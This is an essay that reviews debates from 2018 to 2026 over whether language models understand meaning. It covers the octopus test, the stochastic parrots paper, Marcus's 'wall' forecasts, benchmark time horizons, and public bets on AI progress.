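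| Date | Generator | Scenes right, of 5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Chen's staff |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander's own gradings need some caution, given that he declared victory too early in September 2022. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* also found that model's pictures "fairly convincing", but said Chen might not consider the basketball red enough. The GPT-4o result is clearer, since it got all five scenes right, in the right styles, on the first attempt.

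Vitor conceded the bet but complained that Alexander had shifted the terms slightly, and had claimed victory and then withdrawn the claim, both times without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly and apologised.

Vitor was wrong that the problem would outlast three years of ordinary progress. He also claimed that solving it takes an internal model of the world. We can't tell from the pictures whether he was right about that, because GPT-4o may have acquired such a model in training.

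### One prompt and the class it stands for

Marcus responded within a day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He granted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to Alexander's describing it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". He argued, as he had in 2022, that success on five published prompts does not amount to mastery of the general problem of building a scene correctly from its parts. He also raised the possibility of contamination, since publicly discussed prompts can get into the training data, or a company can train a model on examples written to resemble them.

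Contamination from published failures is a real danger, but a web page that lists GPT-3's mistakes mostly shows a model the wrong continuations. Some pages do explain the right answer, as Marcus and Davis did when they noted that one could tip the dining table on its side. Training examples written to fix a known failure would help a model, and outsiders can't rule them out because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

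The fair way to test for memorisation is with an unpublished prompt of the same kind and difficulty. In 2022 Alexander paired each GPT-2 prompt with a similar one of his own, to check whether OpenAI had just added Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had. A reader who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 reported that it did just as well. In the best example for pictures, Marcus himself asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and it drew the scene correctly. Another user asked ChatGPT for a horse riding a cowboy and got it after one clarifying exchange. These tests are few and informal, but they all had similar results, so memorised prompts probably don't explain the success on scenes like those in the bet.

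New failures were also easy to find. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. All four attempts failed. In the first, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Alexander's article includes a failed request of his own, for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key. He compared the failure to a person hearing a long instruction once and losing track of part of it.

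Marcus's scene is harder than those in the bet because it has more characters to keep apart and most of them don't look the way such things normally do. A generator can fail by drawing an ordinary bear even if it has interpreted the sentence correctly. Whether this class of scenes has been solved depends on how broadly one defines it. GPT-4o could mostly handle two or three objects with their own properties and positions, the kind of scene people had complained about models getting wrong in 2022. If the class includes every scene that words can describe, a single mistake shows that it isn't solved, but many people who draw would also make mistakes by that standard.

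A more informative test would define the class in advance, use prompts generated without checking which ones a model fails, include some that older models got right, and score every answer by the same rule. The lists did none of this, so they could show that a model was unreliable but were a poor basis for predicting what the next one would do.

Marcus ended his article with a new prediction that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. He had found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour. The prediction can't be scored until "easy" is defined, and the time a tester needs to find each failure would be a reasonable measure.

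## The octopus test and the stochastic parrots paper, 2020 to 2026

Marcus and Davis collected models' mistakes, so a better model could make their examples out of date. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets. Better performance could not refute this claim. Their dispute with other researchers went back to a long Twitter thread in 2018, which Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of the field, describes in his blog post *To Dissect an Octopus*.

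### Form and meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean whatever one can observe of language directly, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. By meaning, they mean a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people want to get across by using the expressions. In symbols, meaning is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. To understand an expression is to find the intent that goes with it on that occasion. Expressions also have a standing meaning that stays the same in every context. "It's cold in here" is always about the temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window.

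The argument has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
4. Nobody can learn a relation between two kinds of thing from examples of only one of them.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning. The claim about training data was true of GPT-2, but the conclusion depends mostly on the older idea that one side of a relation isn't enough to learn it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. In 1990 Harnad, who had argued with Pinker and Prince about verbs, asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols.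 He called this the symbol grounding problem, and "grounding" has since become the usual word for the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller asked readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

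The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only send something like congratulations, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and if A survived, she would realize she wasn't talking to B.

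In a second thought experiment, a system reads all the Java programs on a public website but never sees one run, or what output it produces for a given input. Bender and Koller argued that the system could not learn to execute a program.

### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 two prompts and printed the results in appendices. One was A's plea for help against the bear, and GPT-2's continuations would not have helped. The other was "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 did not complete reliably. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

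OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented the octopus test at a conference. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense, and when its prompt included worked examples it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right. Today's chatbots answer the question about the bear with safety advice, such as backing away slowly and not running. The question's wording has been public since 2020, but advice about bears was common on the web long before that.

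The argument from the definitions to the conclusion never used GPT-2's answers. If the premises hold, a system that gives perfect advice about bears still doesn't know what "bear" means. But the remark about pure language models was a prediction about their capabilities, and it was wrong. That also weakens the octopus story, because A discovers the deception only when the octopus fails. If the octopus could have helped with the bear, the story would give no reason, apart from the definition of meaning, to think that anything was missing.

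The octopus had two people's messages to learn from, while GPT-3 had a good part of the web, where people describe bears and ropes at length. That is a fair explanation of why GPT-3 did better, but anyone who uses it to defend the story has to accept that more text can supply what the octopus lacked, at least for giving advice.

Machines have since done well at the test that the octopus was supposed to fail. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was which. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular kind of person, as the human 73% of the time. But five-minute chats are mostly small talk, which the octopus was also expected to manage.

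### The parrots paper and how its claims fared

Bender's next paper on the subject reached a much larger audience. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a draft of it, though Google said she had resigned. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) call a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argue that people find the result meaningful because they automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions behind any text.

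Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of building ever larger models. Those claims don't depend on its definition of a stochastic parrot, and some have held up better than others.

The best-known emissions figure is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It came from earlier work by Emma Strubell and colleagues and covered an automated search through many network designs, which takes much more computing than an ordinary training run. In 2021 Google researchers led by David Patterson calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run. They had an obvious interest in the answer, but they also put the training of GPT-3 at about 552 tonnes, so Bender and colleagues were right about the order of magnitude for large models. Bender and colleagues also suggested that running models could in the long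 run use far more energy than training them, which is likely for ChatGPT if it has the 800 million weekly users that Lupyan reports. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their use to roughly double by 2030. The concern about energy use was sound but had little effect on what companies did.

The paper's main point about data is that a huge collection of web text can still be narrow. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another training set left out every page containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly about sex, which would also remove much of what LGBTQ communities write. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as one could document. Leading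 developers did the opposite, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 it gave no details of how it had assembled the training data, so outsiders can check even less than they could in 2021.

Bender and colleagues also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in how people talk about social questions. They were wrong about this. Companies now release new models several times a year and let them search the web.

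"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted that models would reproduce the prejudices in their training text, including subtle ones that a list of banned words would miss. Later training made models much less likely to produce open abuse. But Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models attached strongly negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English when prompts used the dialect without mentioning race. Training on human feedback hid this prejudice on the surface but did not remove it. These findings are close to what "Stochastic Parrots" predicted.

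The stochastic parrots paper's warning about misplaced trust has held up best. Bender and colleagues feared that people would read fluent text as if someone accountable for its truth had written it. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The paper also foresaw services that write students' term papers.

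Fifth, they claimed that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on tests of understanding, and suggested that the effort spent on beating such tests might have misled the field. Part of their evidence came from experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Such experiments can show that a particular model relied on the clues, but not that every later model would. To support that broader claim, the paper relied on the argument that Bender had made with Koller.

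As a description of how the models work, the parrot definition is either false or too broad to distinguish models from people. If "sequences" means phrases, the models do far more than stitch them together. Gulordava's networks got verb agreement right in nonsense sentences that nobody had ever written, and Lake and Baroni's network used new words in combinations missing from its examples. If "sequences" means single words or pieces of words, everyone who speaks stitches together sequences they have met before. The more interesting part of the definition is the phrase about meaning. The paper also says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", a claim researchers can check by looking inside a network.

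### A board inside the network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello. They gave it lists of moves from millions of games, such as "E3, D3, C4", but not the board or the rules. After training, only about one in ten thousand of its predicted moves was illegal. This held even when the researchers removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not just memorised games.

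The researchers then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square on the board from the first network's internal activity. It got fewer than 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for a probe on an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity to correspond to a board with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe also worked if it was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

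The Othello result is a counterexample to the idea that a network that only predicts sequences can have no model of what the sequences are about. It is less direct evidence about language, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas no text completely determines the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers closed a small share of the streets. A network can therefore predict very well with a model of the world that is partly wrong.

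There is some evidence from models trained on ordinary text. Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) cites a study in which a model trained only on text arranged colour words in much the same pattern as colours have in perception, and another in which models tracked how the objects in a passage changed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Pavlick argued in 2023 that thought experiments can't settle whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, and that researchers have to study the representations themselves.

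### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that words get their meaning from the things they stand for. People understand "justice" and "wit", which don't refer to objects, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to something that doesn't exist. Even for concrete words, the object doesn't determine the meaning. Postage stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and in a country of intelligent ants they might be smells. Something is a stamp, roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter.

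On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the physics equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining each separately. Most people can't say much about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it are still meaningful. Text contains a lot of information about such relations because people with those concepts wrote it. Inferring the concepts from the text is then like inferring gravity from the moon's movements.

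They treat reference as optional rather than irrelevant to a concept, and accept that the octopus doesn't know such things as what a coconut looks like. So they agree with Bender and Koller about what the octopus is missing, but disagree about whether the rest deserves the name "meaning". Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and calls the demand for grounding misguided, since we don't ask a calculator to understand "1+2" before we use it. But he builds on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a few basic words must be understood without definition, or every definition would be circular. Harnad made the same point about the dictionary, and it means that a theory in which all meaning is relations between words still needs an account of how speakers come to understand those basic words.

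Bender and Koller defined meaning by intent rather than reference, so Piantadosi and Hill also had to say what a model could intend. They thought it probable that large models do a simple kind of planning, which was speculative in 2022. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a clear case. When one of its models wrote rhyming verse, it represented possible rhymes internally before it began the line, and when the researchers suppressed one of them, the model wrote a line ending in another. This kind of planning is still far from an intent to tell somebody something.

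### What a perfect reader could learn

Bender and Koller's claim that form is not enough to learn meaning should be possible to prove or disprove for some well-defined languages. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried this with computer code in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Programmers often write assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value. Most of these are true, so they give a reader indirect evidence about what code does. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with the best possible evidence of this kind, one that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context and always gets the right answer.

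If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent without knowing what a number is. For "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+2", and stops at the first yes. When it does the same for "4", it stops at the same string. It labels each expression with the position of the string where it stopped, so two expressions have the same label exactly when they have the same value.

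The learner fails, however, on a family of tiny programs that each check whether a number n is less than M. M has a fixed value in each language, possibly infinite, but the learner doesn't know it. If the learner has asked about every number up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes, M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. The same uncertainty remains no matter how many questions it asks.

Merrill and colleagues see this as support for Bender and Koller, though they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. The support is weak, because their standard allows no errors across infinitely many cases. If the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M with a few well-chosen questions. A learner who could run the programs would see the same string of yeses, so it isn't clear that the learner fails for lack of contact with the world.

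Merrill later published a more favourable result with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen. They proved in 2022 that one could work out from a perfect language model which sentences follow from which, provided that writers avoid stating what they have already implied. When Merrill and others tested real models in 2024, the probabilities did carry this information, but the pattern was the reverse of the one predicted, apparently because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes.

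### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with the example of Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His text is false, but it is still a claim about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

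Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, since the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation, taken from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms by "elm", because they rely on others who can.

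A model's training text comes from the same community. Its words have a history that connects them to things, though Bender and Koller treat the text as bare form. Luke doesn't need to know that history for his word to refer, so a model's word "Peano" could refer to Peano even though the model has never met him. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive answer. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a slightly different question, whether a model can learn the connection between words and things rather than whether its words have one.

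That difference limits what the argument shows. A printed encyclopedia's words refer to Peano too, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia understands them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what an expression means in the language and what a speaker means by it. A model's sentences could have the first kind of meaning without the model meaning anything by them.

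*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes a problem for the view that a model, like a library, only passes on meaning that was already there. Even new sentences can fit this view, because they can inherit their meaning from the human sentences the model learned from. But a model can also make up a new name for a new thing and keep using it, and that name has no earlier human use to inherit its meaning from. One possible explanation, though the example doesn't prove it, is that the model has something like an intention to name the thing.

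### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data included some grounding, to the extent that the data reflected what people intended. Their conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to the systems that most people now use.

Many models train on images paired with captions, which connect the word "coconut" to pictures of coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that these models match human judgements about word meanings better than models trained on text alone. Human feedback makes training depend on people's intentions as well as on words, because people reward answers that do what they wanted. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a 2021 argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that words can refer to things in a chatbot but not in a plain language model.

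Training on checkable problems is the clearest case. When the problems involve software, the training includes what programs do when they run, which the Java example left out. In Bender and Koller's terms, a model trained this way has grounding for code, even if it has none for things like bears.

Someone could defend the old conclusion by treating everything that enters a computer as more form. Searle argued this way in 1980, when critics proposed putting his symbol system inside a robot with a camera. He replied that the camera would only deliver more symbols. But the same could be said of the nerve signals from a human eye, so this defense also needs a reason why brains are different. Searle's reason was that the biology of brains matters, while Bender and Koller's argument about text doesn't include one.

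### Where Bender and the field stand

Bender has not softened her position. *The AI Con* (2025), a popular book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues against the AI industry's claims and describes language models as machines that extrude synthetic text. In a passage that Lupyan quotes, the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The word "only" is no longer accurate for a system that has also trained on images and on the results of its own actions. Whether the models have communicative intent is still an open question, and it was always harder to test.

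Lupyan calls the parrot label an insult to the intelligence of hundreds of millions of users, who he says can tell real competence from parroting. This is a poor argument against Bender in particular, since she expects people to see meaning in fluent text whether or not it is there. Lupyan's better point is that the models can do the things people use language for, which requires more than parroting.

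Other researchers were divided before ChatGPT existed. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts and five co-authors concluded that scepticism about future models' understanding "may be premature", though they did not think it obvious that such models would ever understand. The 2022 survey found the same division. Of those who took a side, about half were willing to grant understanding to a model trained only on text, and two-thirds to one that also had images. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that about one researcher in six thought the octopus lacked understanding only because it had no contact with the world, and that a third would have denied it understanding even if it could see.

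## Forecasts that deep learning would hit a wall, 2018 to 2026

Bender and Koller argued mainly about meaning, while Gary Marcus also forecast how well the models would perform. He expected that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would soon stop improving much unless researchers added something else to it. Large language models are built with deep learning, so his forecasts can be compared with their later performance. The comparison requires care because he hedged, rarely gave dates, and later described his best-known forecast differently from how most readers had understood it.

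### Ten limits in 2018

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". He quoted François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who believed that image and speech recognition had reached diminishing returns in 2016 or 2017.

Marcus listed ten limits, and nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far". He traced many of them to the problem he had found with even and odd numbers, which was that networks break down on cases outside the range of their training examples. Since people can always produce sentences unlike any they have seen or heard, he thought deep learning was a poor fit for understanding language.

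Some of these limits did not last long. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister older than 10 and younger than 21, and pointed out that people can use the word as soon as they hear the definition. He wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism" for learning from definitions. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them in sensible sentences. Marcus made a stronger claim about common sense, writing that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". One of his examples was whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. This was in effect a prediction about what deep learning could do, and it proved wrong when later models answered most of the prompts he had published.

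He also proposed harder tests for the field, including eighth-grade science questions. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI announced that its program Aristo, which relied heavily on language models, had correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York eighth-grade exam.

His points about trust and transparency have held up better. He complained that deep learning systems are right most of the time but easily fooled, and that nobody can tell from the weights why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers can now partly explain some answers, as Anthropic's team did with rhyming verse, but they can't do it routinely, and they have no complete defence against inputs designed to fool a model.

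### The headline of 2022 and the essay under it

Marcus's most famous forecast is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In the text he was more cautious and wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022), Gary Marcus gave three reasons to doubt that enlarging the models would be enough. Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as understanding. Their scaling laws were observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. And DeepMind had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

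The first two points are correct, but neither gives a reason to expect a slowdown soon. The third was about the models of the time and turned out to be a poor guide to the next ones. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that it was a significant advance over GPT-3.

Other people's forecasts had failed too. Marcus's 2022 essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better within five years. Marcus noted that no radiologist had been replaced.

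He also didn't predict that AI as a whole would stall. He wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because more researchers were combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine as flexible as a person.

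Marcus made two different forecasts in the essay. He wrote that bigger networks alone will not become AGI, and he raised the possibility that progress was about to slow. People who laugh at the headline usually have the slowdown in mind, but Marcus defends the forecast about AGI.

### Diminishing returns, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had levelled off. Marcus took this as confirmation of his view, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a critical article, Marcus wrote that he would "bet a lot" on returns from language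 models diminishing "now or very soon".

The phrase "diminishing returns" needs pinning down, because in one sense the returns had been diminishing all along. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 has the form

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the model's average prediction error and C is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it removes only 11% of the error. The next 11% costs ten times as much again. The optimists knew this and expected small drops in prediction error to bring large gains in what a model could do. A wall would mean that the error stopped falling along this curve, or that the falls stopped being useful.

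OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model, in February 2025, and many users found it only modestly better than earlier models. The same month, Marcus published an essay in Fortune with the phrase "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its title. When GPT-5 came out in August, he called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. But GPT-5 was a weak test of scaling because it probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI.

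In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release widely. Marcus responded with an essay collecting security researchers' reactions. According to Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, one of them pointed out that the model's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain security features switched off, and built on results from an earlier Claude model. Others had given the same flaws to small, cheap models, which produced much of the same analysis. These are good reasons to discount the announcement, though the comparison with small models is weaker evidence, because analysing a flaw that someone else has already located is much easier than finding it in a large program. When OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September, Marcus disputed that it was AGI (*AGI has arrived*, Expansión, September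 2026).

### What the measurements show

Two organisations have tracked progress in ways that let readers compare models from different years. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

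| Model | Released | Epoch index | METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The time horizons of the first two models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later, METR changed its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The figure for Mythos comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), where METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

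Neither measure shows a slowdown after March 2022, and both show progress speeding up from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. If the forecast of a wall meant that progress would soon slow, these figures are strong evidence against it.

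It is less clear whether size alone would have been enough, because developers changed their method in the same period. The speed-up coincided with OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models in September 2024 and with the wider use of tools. So the disappointing reports about pre-training in late 2024 are compatible with the faster progress afterwards.

Marcus and Davis criticised METR's graph in May 2025, partly because completing a task half the time is a low standard. This matters to anyone who needs reliable work. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at more than two hours for 50% success, but only about 25 minutes for 80%. The 80% horizon has also grown quickly, though. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put its doubling time at a little over four months. Epoch's index has a different weakness. Its points have no natural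 meaning, so nobody can say whether the step from 150 to 167 is worth as much to users as an equal step earlier.

### Whether today's systems are hybrids

Marcus has recommended joining neural networks to symbolic methods since *The Algebraic Mind*, and in the 2018 paper he called deep learning "one tool among many". In the Nautilus essay he described two successes as hybrids. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined networks with tree search, a procedure from the 1950s that works through possible moves and replies. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, uses hand-designed representations of three-dimensional structure. His main evidence against pure deep learning was a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where the best symbolic program beat the best network by three to one.

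By this way of counting, much of the progress since 2024 came from hybrids, usually called "neurosymbolic" systems. When a model writes a short program to do a sum, an interpreter, which is a symbolic machine, does the calculation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, consists of a language model inside ordinary software that gives it files, runs its code and returns the error messages. Marcus welcomed such developments. AIFans' *Gary Marcus* lists an essay he published in April 2026 called "Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI".

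Some critics count the same systems as successes for deep learning. In a March 2026 discussion of Marcus's record, copied on Frontpage, one commenter wrote that recent progress came mostly from reinforcement learning, which trains the same kind of network, and that Marcus should admit he was wrong about the wall. Another, a former admirer, argued that programming assistants are the hybrids Marcus had asked for and that he had failed to give them credit. The second criticism is unfair given the April essay, but the two comments show that even his critics disagree about what the systems are.

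Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hybrid", which covers several arrangements. During reinforcement learning, an ordinary program may check the model's answers, but the finished model contains no symbolic part. When a model writes out its working, the text contains symbols, but the network produces every step. A symbolic system does some of the work only when the model calls a calculator or runs code, and even then the network has learned when to call it and what input to give it.

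Marcus's argument succeeds against people who rejected symbolic methods entirely. He reports that Hinton told European leaders that further investment in symbolic approaches would be "a huge mistake", yet a language model is plainly more useful when it can run code. The argument is much weaker as a case that networks can't reason well without symbolic machinery. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and one of the systems used a program that checked each step of a proof, so this was a hybrid approach. A year later, the models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that solved five problems worked in ordinary English, without a proof checker. The companies have not published how they trained these models, so symbolic programs may have helped during training.

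### The bets

On May 30, 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, made the offer public in Fortune after other people had added to the original $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these five things by 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
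- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk never accepted the offer, so no money depends on it. Forecasters have since come to expect Marcus to lose. In January 2025 users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. These odds appear beside the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The proofs no longer look far off. Josef Urban, a Czech computer scientist, reported in January 2026 that language models had turned much of a standard topology textbook into checkable proofs, with most of the work costing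 about $100.

Marcus did find an opponent for a later bet. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced the terms on December 30, 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

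Four of the tasks repeat or extend those in the Musk challenge, which also had a cooking task that this list omits. The others include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing short biographies without made-up facts. The last three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to manage at least one of these three even if it does everything else.

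At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Metaculus users put his chance at 17% in January 2025. The bet is still open, but a win for Marcus wouldn't show that progress had stalled. He would win even if systems could do all seven of the ordinary tasks, which would have surprised nearly everyone in 2022.

### The scorecards

Marcus has graded his own forecasts, usually favorably. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, no robust solution to hallucinations (models' invented facts), modest lasting adoption by companies, and no "massive advance". Either no GPT-5 or a disappointing GPT-5 would fit the last prediction. Most of this came true, but OpenAI showed its first reasoning models that autumn, and whether they were a massive advance is a matter of judgment. The creator of a prediction market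 copied on Mantic's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* calls his gradings for 2024 "somewhat debatable". His forecasts for 2029 are less open to argument. One is that driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people.

A review on the forum LessWrong, *2025 in AI predictions*, compared Marcus's forecasts with other people's. Marcus had written that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. This was a cautious forecast, and it's hard to settle without the panel to decide what counts as solving a task. The optimists in the review did badly. Musk had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the review rates "mostly false". It rates two other forecasts false: a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize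 problems, among the hardest in mathematics, and the programmer Victor Taelin's bet on AGI by the end of 2025.

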